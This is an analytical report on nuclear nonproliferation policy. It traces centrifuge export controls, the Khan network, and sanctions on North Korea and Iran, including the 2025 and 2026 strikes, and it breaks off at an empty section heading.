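The United States began restricting centrifuges long before the NPT. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three from a firm in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. The machines would have needed many years to produce enough material for a bomb, but the State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the occupation authorities refused it (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*).

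By 1960 scientists had much better centrifuges. The company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory for the American government estimated how long different countries would need to make weapon material with them. A highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years, and an intermediate one such as Brazil six and a half. A non-industrial country such as Egypt would need eight years, with help from an industrial country. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands then agreed to keep their centrifuge research secret. In late 1966, 495 Americans were cleared to see centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 cleared to see nuclear weapons information.

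Officials had doubts about this policy from the start. British experts argued that scientists had already published enough for a country to build inefficient centrifuges that could make bomb material. John McCone, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, thought keeping the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

### How each failure led to new controls

Under the NPT, members may export nuclear material and specially designed nuclear equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards, but the treaty did not list the equipment. Fifteen states met between 1971 and 1974 to work this out, according to the official history in *Export Controls* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its Swiss chairman, and its "trigger list" named the goods whose sale would require safeguards. The list did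 not cover technology such as blueprints. France, a major exporter that had not signed the NPT, stayed out of the committee, so other suppliers worried that it would undercut them.

India's 1974 test made these gaps urgent. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy", because India had used American heavy water. He brought seven main suppliers together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France feared the group would look like a cartel and joined only after Kissinger promised it would decide by consensus. Under the new guidelines, which covered technology as well as goods, suppliers were to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

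The group did not agree to require full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) attributes this to French opposition. The Carter administration had also become preoccupied with reprocessing, which it preferred to pursue elsewhere. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

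Pakistan was buying equipment for its enrichment programme during those years, mostly dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses and which the guidelines did not cover. Britain noticed as early as 1976, but had no regular forum for organising a response. In 1978 it decided to control exports of one important item, and then asked other manufacturing countries one by one to do the same. A British official explained that treating every such export as suspect would penalise British industry, while accepting any reasonable explanation would let some goods reach a weapons programme. Meanwhile the United States persuaded France to cancel a reprocessing plant for Pakistan, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment.

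Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, though politics would still have hindered coordination. Britain was wary of involving the Soviet Union, a member of the group, because it feared that Moscow would use the issue to build closer ties with Pakistan.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme persuaded suppliers to close many of these gaps. In 1992 they adopted a second list, covering about 65 dual-use items according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear states, which was easier now that France was joining the NPT. Members began telling one another which export licences they had refused, which made it harder for a rejected buyer to turn to another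 supplier. But they could agree only to exercise restraint in selling enrichment technology.

### Kemp's argument that almost any state can build centrifuges

Export controls can restrict only what a state needs to import. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters can control. Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, compared the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and drew on declassified American and British studies. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, he put the number of programmes at 21 and said the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

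Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports one expert's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few people and minimal technical resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different figure in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, saying that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

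Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that home-grown programmes took an average of two years to complete a simple centrifuge. The Oak Ridge contractor forecast five to eight years in 1960, but that forecast covered the time needed to produce weapon material, which takes many centrifuges running together.

The historical comparison also has a selection problem. Governments that start centrifuge programmes probably have good reason to think they can finish, and the successful countries include Italy and Sweden. Their success does not show that a country with much less industry could do the same. Kemp answers that basic centrifuges have not become harder to build, while industry in developing countries has improved greatly. This is a good answer for tools and materials, but he accepts that a state must also be able to run a research programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose institutions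 held them back.

He reasons that something other than technology must be restraining states, since many can enrich uranium but few have built a bomb. He points to good relations with the United States, the absence of serious threats and the norm against nuclear weapons. He concludes that governments should reduce the threats that make states want a bomb and strengthen the norm, so that a leader who seeks one is "vilified, instead of worshipped". He compares this with the treatment of dictators who built chemical weapons. The comparison is rather weak, since the United States and the Soviet Union had the largest chemical arsenals without becoming outcasts.

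American officials had long known that export controls could not stop home-grown programmes. In an official assessment of the 1975 supplier guidelines, they wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development of a weapons capability. Kemp provides evidence that most countries are now capable of such development.

### What the Khan network shows

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. In 1974, about fifteen years after four governments had agreed to keep centrifuge technology secret, he passed centrifuge designs to Pakistan. He returned home the next year to work on its programme and bought equipment through contacts among Urenco's suppliers. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Private firms and middlemen could supply a weapons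 programme even when their governments opposed it.

Braun and Chyba described such trade as "rings" in which new nuclear states and other developing countries help one another. They concluded that controls on the traditional suppliers were still necessary but no longer sufficient.

Yet the network served its customers badly. Montgomery points out that Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole, and that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan dropped its own work on a simpler centrifuge and had to change its enrichment plans to suit Khan's design. Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years to complete, three times the average for simple centrifuges developed domestically. Libya and Iran inherited the same problems. Khan said that both countries lacked the infrastructure, trained workers and know-how.

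Buying from the network also exposed its customers to detection. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they had a ship, the *BBC China*, intercepted after tracking its cargo from the factory. Libya gave up its programme that year without having enriched uranium for a bomb. North Korea had more success, partly because it soon began making the parts itself.

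Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation because it slowed the programmes down. This is plausible for Pakistan if it would otherwise have finished a simpler machine, though the two-year figure is an average for other countries and Pakistan might have taken longer. It is much less plausible for Libya, which could not assemble a plant it had bought and probably would not have built one on its own. Khan may have wasted Libya's money without preventing it from getting a bomb.

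It is also hard for Kemp to explain why the states that most wanted a bomb bought centrifuges from Khan if developing them at home was so easy. Carnegie's *Parsing Hype* (2010), an account of a discussion with Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, says that states seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone. Most of Kemp's countries did develop centrifuges alone, but many of them, like Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon.

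Montgomery thinks these governments lacked confidence in their own industry and wanted a shortcut. If they were right about their industry, centrifuges were still scarce for the countries that mattered most, and export controls could do a lot to stop those countries. If they were wrong, controls worked partly because these governments underestimated their own industry, and a later government could learn from their mistake. Libya is consistent with the first explanation, and Pakistan and North Korea are consistent with the second.

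### How much is a delay worth?

Defenders of export controls can argue that controls are useful even if they cannot stop every programme. A state that cannot buy good equipment has to spend time finding poor substitutes or learning to make its own. Each purchase also gives foreign intelligence agencies a chance to notice the programme. Jenkins says Kemp accepts much of this, including that controls force states to spend time solving problems themselves and can keep them from building high-performance machines.

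The two sides mainly differ over what counts as success. Kemp considers a control a failure if a determined state can eventually enrich uranium anyway, while the defenders consider it a success if it gives other governments time to act. Reliable estimates of the time gained are hard to find. The 1960 forecasts were guesses about future programmes, and the four extra years Pakistan seems to have needed resulted from its use of a stolen design, not directly from export controls.

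A delay can stop a programme by giving something else time to end it, such as a new government, a deal or a loss of interest. As an illustration, if a programme has the same chance p of ending this way each year, the chance that it is still running after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the effect of controls that double the time a programme needs from five years to ten.

| Yearly chance of ending for political reasons | Still running after 5 years | Still running after 10 years |
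|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |

The same five-year delay stops far more programmes from finishing when there is a good chance of political change. Libya took so long that its government eventually traded its programme away. Pakistan also took many years, but Washington made little use of the time. So export controls are most useful when governments use the extra time to reduce demand for nuclear weapons, as Kemp wants them to.

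Kemp says that secret centrifuge programmes are extremely hard to detect, and the Khan network was easier to find because its customers kept buying parts from abroad. If strict export controls lead a government to make everything at home, they may slow its programme but also make it harder for foreign agencies to detect.

### Supplier controls today

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Suppliers have strengthened their rules after past failures, and Montgomery expects them to do so again if new manufacturing methods make proliferation much easier. Tariff disputes may make that harder now. The Stimson Center's *US Tariffs (Re)Take Center Stage* warns that trade disputes distract friendly governments from coordinating export controls, and that customs officers busy with tariffs may miss suspicious shipments.

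Supply-side controls can also have unwanted effects, which Daniel Salisbury examines in the 2025 book *Atomic Backfires*. The Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, an interview with one of the book's editors, summarises Salisbury's finding that blanket restrictions often strengthen illegal networks and push potential American partners towards Russia and China. This is an argument for narrower controls, since a country that only wants reactor fuel has less reason to look for another supplier if it can buy fuel easily.

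A bigger problem is that the United States may be less willing to apply the rules to its friends. Dalton (2026) examines what would happen if Washington let friendly states acquire nuclear weapons and abandoned the nonproliferation system. He calls the idea that the weapons would solve these states' security problems "wishful thinking". Such a change would weaken export controls even if centrifuges became no easier to build, because the controls depend on suppliers refusing sales they have commercial or political reasons to make.

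This question came up over Saudi Arabia before the recent strains. *America's Nuclear Export Controls are Fundamentally Flawed* (Gilinsky and Sokolski, 2019) says that an American nuclear agreement with the kingdom should definitely bar enrichment, but questions whether that would be enough to keep it from making bombs. If a supplier allows a non-nuclear state to enrich uranium for reactors, inspectors can watch the plant, which they cannot do with a secret one. But the state also gains trained staff and a stock of partly enriched uranium that it could enrich further for a bomb.

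## How sanctions are meant to work, and what happened in North Korea

Export controls cover particular goods, whoever the buyer is. Sanctions target a country and usually restrict much more, including its trade, its banks and the aid it receives. They can deny a nuclear programme inputs, such as special steel or the foreign currency to pay for it. They can also make continuing the programme so harmful to the country that its government gives way. Seeing this punishment can deter other governments from starting a programme.

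Only denial is purely a supply-side measure. Coercion and deterrence work by making the bomb less attractive to a government that may be able to build one. One sanction can serve more than one purpose. A ban on coal exports, for example, takes money from the programme and also hurts people whose support the ruler needs. But the conditions for success differ. Denial requires nearly every supplier to take part, though it can then work even on a government that would never back down. Coercion requires a government that minds the losses and believes they will stop if it complies. Deterrence works best when the threat of sanctions is enough, so its successes don't appear in a list of sanctions imposed.

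### Miller's case for the threat of sanctions

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that deterrence is where sanctions have done most of their work. He assumes that leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before they start a programme. In simplified form (the notation is not his), let B be what the government expects to gain from seeking a bomb, S what sanctions would cost it, p the chance of suffering them if it goes ahead, and r the chance of suffering them even if it holds back. It should hold back when

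(p − r) × S > B

Until the 1970s the probability of sanctions (p) was low, because the United States had not consistently punished countries that sought nuclear weapons. Congress then limited the government's discretion. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off American aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without full safeguards, and the Glenn amendment of 1977 did much the same for reprocessing and nuclear tests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of buying American reactors and fuel. The harm sanctions would do (S) varies with how much a country depends on American trade, aid and troops.

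If Miller is right, the states most vulnerable to sanctions seldom start a programme, and those that do start are the ones sanctions hurt least. Suppose that 30 governments want a bomb and 20 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 18 of the 20. The other two start anyway because they think Washington is bluffing, and the ten that do not depend on the United States also start. Washington sanctions all 12, and only the two dependent ones give way. The success rate among sanctioned states would be 17 per cent, although American policy had stopped 20 of the 30 governments.

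Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, discussed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), finds that sanctions ended a programme already under way in three of 22 cases, or 14 per cent. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. But the success rate would also be low if sanctions seldom worked and threats deterred nobody, so the evidence for deterrence has to come from programmes that never began.

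That evidence is fairly good. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. In Miller's statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat had become credible. He also points out that no country firmly aligned with Washington has begun a programme since the late 1970s.

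Two of the roundtable's reviewers point out that the NPT and the suppliers' new controls date from the same decade. Miller replies that the treaty alone was not enough, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa started programmes between 1970 and 1976. He doubts that supply controls explain the pattern either, since they should have held back unaligned states as much as American allies.

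Miller's point about the treaty is stronger than his point about supply. He notes that there is no clear case of a European government exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology after 1980, while China and Pakistan kept helping states such as Iran, Algeria and Libya, which were not American allies. So supply may have tightened most for the states also most exposed to American sanctions.

Miller also infers governments' thinking mainly from their actions, and accepts that he has little direct evidence of their deliberations. Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the roundtable, objects that Washington made too many exceptions for its policy to count as universal. President Carter, for example, waived the 1978 act so that India could keep receiving fuel. Such exceptions lower p, and probably lower it most for states that expect to be useful to Washington.

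### Taiwan gives way twice

Taiwan is one of Miller's main cases, and one of the few in which sanctions pressure stopped a programme that had already begun. It became interested in the bomb after China's 1964 test. It bought a Canadian heavy-water research reactor of the same basic type as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion, and worked on ways to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. The United States was Taiwan's protector, main export market and source of fuel for its power stations. In 1976 and 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan abandon reprocessing, and Taiwan agreed.

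Taiwan started a nuclear weapons programme even though states that depend on the United States should be the easiest to deter. Miller argues that Taiwan began before Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible, so it did not expect to be punished. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, argues more generally that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. South Korea, which also started early and gave way, fits the same explanation.

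Taiwanese scientists seem to have resumed secret work on separating plutonium in the 1980s, although Taiwan already knew from experience how Washington would react. The work ended in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Taiwan gave way both times it was caught, which is strong evidence that dependence makes a state easy to coerce. The case is weaker evidence that dependence deters a state from trying, because a dependent government may still take the risk if it thinks it can hide its work.

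### A programme with little to deny

North Korea had almost none of Taiwan's vulnerabilities. The United States had embargoed trade with it since the Korean War, so Washington had few penalties left to threaten. Only the Soviet Union and China had real leverage.

The Soviet Union and China both refused to help North Korea build nuclear weapons. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) describes how the North asked both countries for a weapons programme in the early 1960s, asked China again after China's first nuclear test, and later approached East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union would only train scientists and help with a declared peaceful programme. By the end of the 1970s, Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, had ordered his engineers to build their own reactor at Yongbyon.

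North Korea's engineers chose a design that left outsiders very little to withhold. The reactor used graphite and natural uranium, so it needed neither foreign enriched fuel nor heavy water. The engineers copied British reactors and a Belgian reprocessing plant from published information. An American official later called North Korea's nuclear weapons programme the "most indigenous" in the Third World.

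In 1985 Moscow persuaded North Korea to join the NPT by promising it power reactors, but inspectors did not arrive until 1992. They soon found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further access and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that people who call North Korea a failure of the treaty overlook its role in detecting the discrepancy. The discovery came 14 years before the first nuclear test, which was ample warning.

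The Clinton administration tried to organise United Nations sanctions in 1993 and 1994. China obstructed them because it feared strong sanctions could bring down the North Korean government and send refugees across the border. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading spent fuel from its reactor, which would let it separate more plutonium, and Washington considered bombing Yongbyon.

### The Agreed Framework

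Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and outlined a deal with Kim Il Sung, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium facilities under inspection and stay in the NPT. The United States promised fuel oil, help in getting two light-water power reactors, and gradual progress towards lifting sanctions and establishing normal relations.

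The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. North Korea had been building two much larger reactors, which it never finished, so the deal probably kept it from building up far more plutonium. The United States delivered oil late, started late on the reactors it had promised, and lifted few sanctions, partly because Congress opposed the deal. In the late 1990s, North Korea began secretly acquiring enrichment technology from the Khan network.

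In October 2002 the George W. Bush administration accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the deal collapsed within months. The United States stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. By the end of 2004 the head of the IAEA thought North Korea had enough plutonium for four to six bombs.

Miller and Narang blame both sides. They cite the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, who thinks Washington saw the deal as mainly about nonproliferation while Pyongyang cared most about the promise of normal relations. If so, the delays were more damaging than they looked in Washington.

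In the terms used above, North Korea had learned that r was high and that it might suffer sanctions even while it kept the freeze. Miller develops this point in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). A threat of punishment is useful only if a government believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. Doubt about this grew in 2011, when the United States backed the air campaign that helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, eight years after he gave up Libya's nuclear programme. Miller suggests bringing Congress into nuclear deals earlier and making sanctions relief quick and substantial.

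### Sanctions after the bomb

Six-nation talks hosted by China began in August 2003. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for political and economic concessions. The United States imposed new financial sanctions at about the same time, and North Korea boycotted the talks. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, citing the sanctions as one reason. The Security Council began the series of resolutions that now make up most of the sanctions regime only after that test.

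| Date | Event | Main resolution that followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test, under 1 kiloton | 1718: bans trade in major arms and sales of luxury goods |
| May 2009 | Second test, 2 to 8 kilotons | 1874: widens the arms embargo and tightens financial rules |
| February 2013 | Third test | 2094: more restrictions on banking and cash transfers |
| January 2016 | Fourth test | 2270: requires inspection of all cargo and restricts mineral exports |
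| September 2016 | Fifth test | 2321: caps coal exports |
| July 2017 | Long-range missile tests | 2371: bans exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| September 2017 | Sixth test, well over 100 kilotons | 2375: bans textile exports and limits oil imports |
| November 2017 | Long-range missile test | 2397: caps refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and sends workers abroad home |

For the first ten years, these measures mostly targeted weapons, luxury goods, and particular banks and companies. The Council did not restrict ordinary trade until 2016, after the fourth test. The trade restrictions had a severe effect. South Korea's trade promotion agency estimated that North Korean exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018, to roughly $240 million.

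By that time North Korea had an arsenal, though nobody outside the country knows how large. The American Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2017 that it might have as many as 60 weapons, while SIPRI put the figure at about 50 for January 2025. The arsenal is unlikely to have shrunk in between, so the two bodies probably made different guesses about how much of its uranium and plutonium North Korea had turned into weapons.

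The broad sanctions did seem to push North Korea to offer concessions. When Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi in 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main economic sanctions passed since 2016. Trump refused because the offer left other nuclear sites untouched, and there is no sign that Kim would have traded the whole arsenal for sanctions relief.

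### Where the sanctions leaked

China handles more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade, so the effect of sanctions depends on how strictly China enforces them. In 2006, China and Russia weakened the rules on inspecting cargo. China enforced the 2017 bans strictly at first, which caused North Korea's exports to collapse, but enforced them less strictly later. A United Nations panel of experts repeatedly documented ships transferring coal and oil to one another at sea to evade the limits.

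North Korea also found income that the Security Council had not anticipated. The panel investigated 58 suspected cyberattacks that took place between 2017 and 2023, mostly on cryptocurrency companies, and valued the thefts at about $3 billion. Thieves lose part of what they steal when they convert it into usable money, so the programme cannot have received all of it. Even so, the thefts may have been worth more than the country's legal exports in the worst years of the sanctions.

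In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The sanctions remain in force, but the Security Council no longer has an independent body of experts reporting on violations.

The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team later that year to take over the reporting. Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's trade with Russia, including arms sent to Russia and oil sent to North Korea. Russia sent more than a million barrels of refined oil between March and October 2024, at least twice the amount the Council allows from all countries in a full year. According to the second report, in October 2025, North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024. That is about $1.6 billion a year, nearly seven times its estimated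 exports in 2018. The team can publish such findings, but China and Russia, the governments that would have to act on them, are not members.

The sanctions have also not stopped North Korea from building enrichment plants. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009 and works from satellite images and photographs in the state media. The Straits Times article *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* summarises an August 2026 report in which the agency identified a second enrichment building at Yongbyon. The building has two floors and room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium step by step. The agency also saw signs that an annex built in 2024 at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been operating since January.

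The older Yongbyon plant is growing too. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board in November that an extension begun in mid-September was complete on the outside by late October. Zwirko (2026), in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, notes that the specialist service NK Pro had already reported the work in September. The finished exterior does not show that centrifuges are running inside, and the figure of 28 cascades refers to capacity, not the number installed. But a government short of money or parts would probably not build new halls this quickly unless it expected to fill them.

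### What the case tests

Supply-side theorists can argue that North Korea is weak evidence that denial fails, because other countries never properly tried to withhold technology and trade. The Soviet Union trained its scientists, the Khan network sold it centrifuge technology, China kept trading with it, and the strictest sanctions came eleven years after its first nuclear test. Demand-side theorists can reply that a government so afraid of invasion, and so indifferent to its people's poverty, would have built the bomb whatever others withheld.

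The plutonium programme supports the demand-side explanation. North Korea had its own uranium, and the designs were public. To deny it the first bomb, other states would have had to refuse the training and research reactor that Moscow provided in the 1950s and 1960s, before any denial regime existed. Other countries got much more foreign help and built no bomb. Miller and Narang point out that North Korea had far fewer civilian nuclear agreements than Ireland, Portugal or Indonesia. The enrichment programme fits the supply-side explanation better, because it began with foreign technology, and stopping the Khan network sooner would probably have delayed it by years.

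Still, the claim that no sanctions could have been tight enough is hard to test. Miller and Narang make a similar criticism of the realist Kenneth Waltz's view that nobody could stop a determined state. Outsiders cannot measure determination, so they tend to infer it from success. The eight-year freeze suggests that North Korea's demand was partly negotiable, at least for plutonium and while it hoped for something in return.

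Theories about badly run dictatorships made worse predictions about North Korea. Hymans, who expects such regimes to ruin their own nuclear projects, wrote in 2012 that the country could hope for a "snail's pace" at best. Five years later it tested a device that yielded well over 100 kilotons. By one estimate, its nuclear programme employs 9,000 to 15,000 people. A poor state can apparently protect a project of that size from its own economic failures, which is also a reason to doubt that general trade sanctions will deprive it of resources.

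A third explanation gives more weight to military force than to supply or demand. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that North Korea succeeded because South Korea would not risk a war to stop it. In June 1994, President Kim Young-sam pleaded with the American ambassador, and then Clinton, not to bomb Yongbyon. Fourteen years later, he told an American diplomat that a strike would have left everyone better off. Two of his successors also ruled out force.

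Seoul had good reason to object, since much of South Korea lies within range of the North's artillery. But the account of how Kim changed Clinton's mind comes largely from Kim's memoir, and Carter's deal had removed the immediate reason for a strike. Miller and Narang add that North Korea took the threat of attack seriously in both 1994 and 2003. It accepted limits in 1994, when Washington also offered it something, but continued the programme in 2003. This suggests that threats worked better when combined with an offer.

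Three kinds of evidence would help to separate these views, and one is where the centrifuge parts come from. If the centrifuges at Yongbyon and Kangson still depend on imported steel, carbon fibre or electronics, blocking more of these imports could slow the expansion even now. If North Korea makes nearly everything itself, blocking imports would have little effect. Inspectors could learn a good deal from examining one machine, and intelligence agencies may learn something from seized shipments.

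Money is easier to observe. If governments blocked most of the stolen cryptocurrency for a year or two and construction continued at the same rate, that would show that income does not limit the programme. The programme survived the 2017 trade bans, but they were only a partial test because the thefts had begun to replace the lost trade before anyone could see the bans' full effect.

North Korean archives probably hold the most useful evidence, which is the date when Kim Jong Il, who led the country from 1994, gave the order to seek enrichment technology. If he gave it before the Americans fell behind on their promises, he may never have meant to stop, and faster deliveries of oil would have changed little. If he gave it afterwards, as a hedge against a failing deal, his government's demand for the bomb depended partly on what it was offered. In that case, more reliable relief might have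 achieved more in the 1990s than tighter sanctions.

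## Sanctions, air strikes and Iran's nuclear programme

Other governments did not seriously restrict North Korea's trade until after it had tested a nuclear weapon. They began earlier with Iran and tried more measures. They restricted its oil sales and banks, sabotaged its centrifuges and signed a nuclear agreement with it. The United States then left the agreement and later joined Israel in bombing Iran's nuclear plants. As far as anyone outside Iran knows, the country still had no nuclear weapon in early December 2026.

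The table follows the programme through these changes. The figures come mostly from IAEA reports.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006, before UN sanctions | 164 | 3.5% | Almost none |
| November 2013, before the interim deal | About 19,000 | 20% | About 5,000 kg |
| May 2018, when the United States left the 2015 agreement | About 6,100 | 3.67% | About 124 kg |
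| June 2025, before the first strikes | Roughly 20,000 | 60% | About 9,040 kg |
| December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Sanctions and the 2015 agreement

An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The next year Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and American intelligence later concluded that it had also stopped a weapons programme in 2003. According to CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts*, Iran rejected a European offer in August 2005 and resumed work at Natanz in January 2006. The Security Council voted unanimously for sanctions that December.

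The early UN sanctions were narrow. They covered nuclear and missile goods, and a March 2007 resolution froze the assets of 28 people and organisations. Iran kept expanding its nuclear programme. In 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, under a mountain near Qom, and in 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor.

The United States and Europe then targeted Iran's whole economy. Washington threatened to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and in January 2012 the European Union announced a ban on Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, but its installed centrifuges more than doubled in number over much the same period.

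American and Iranian officials had meanwhile begun secret talks in Oman. These led to an interim deal in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015, which Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China also joined. For 15 years, Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium. It had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, stop enriching at Fordow and admit inspectors to more places. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would now need at least a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

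President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps. Two of the biggest steps followed attacks. In late 2020 assassins killed the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the earlier weapons work, and parliament then passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran began enriching to 60 per cent. The IAEA says no other state without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to that level (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*).

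Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is very close to weapon grade. From every thousand atoms of natural uranium, an ideal plant removes about 988 to reach 60 per cent and only about four more to reach 90. In 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks. Turning that material into a working weapon would take longer.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

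Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations and two days before a planned round of US-Iran talks. American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one that Iran had just declared at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown outside Iran.

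Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July and agreed in Cairo in September to let inspections resume. But Britain, France and Germany had already started "snapback", the 2015 agreement's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. In October Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had therefore cancelled the Cairo arrangement, according to JNS, a news service.

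The second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The main fighting lasted about 40 days. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes the diplomacy that followed: a ceasefire in April, a memorandum of understanding in June that soon fell apart over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and further talks in September that settled nothing.

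Also in September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the board acted because Iran would not give inspectors access to the bombed sites or update its reports on nuclear material. The previous referral, in 2006, led to the first UN sanctions. This one will probably not lead to Security Council action, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any resolution.

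On 12 November the Assembly of Experts called it an "unavoidable necessity" to review Iran's military doctrine and consider leaving the NPT. The treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. About ten withdrawal proposals are before parliament, and 130 of its members asked in September for a review of Iran's membership, according to El Comercio. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the state had decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. There is no sign that the state has made that decision.

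By early December neither side was fighting a full war or negotiating peace. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had redirected at least 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed until Washington met seven conditions. Nobody has published the full list, but Asharq Al-Awsat infers from officials' statements that it includes an end to sanctions and the blockade, compensation, and guarantees against further attack. Trump said he no longer needed a deal, and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

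### What inspectors cannot verify

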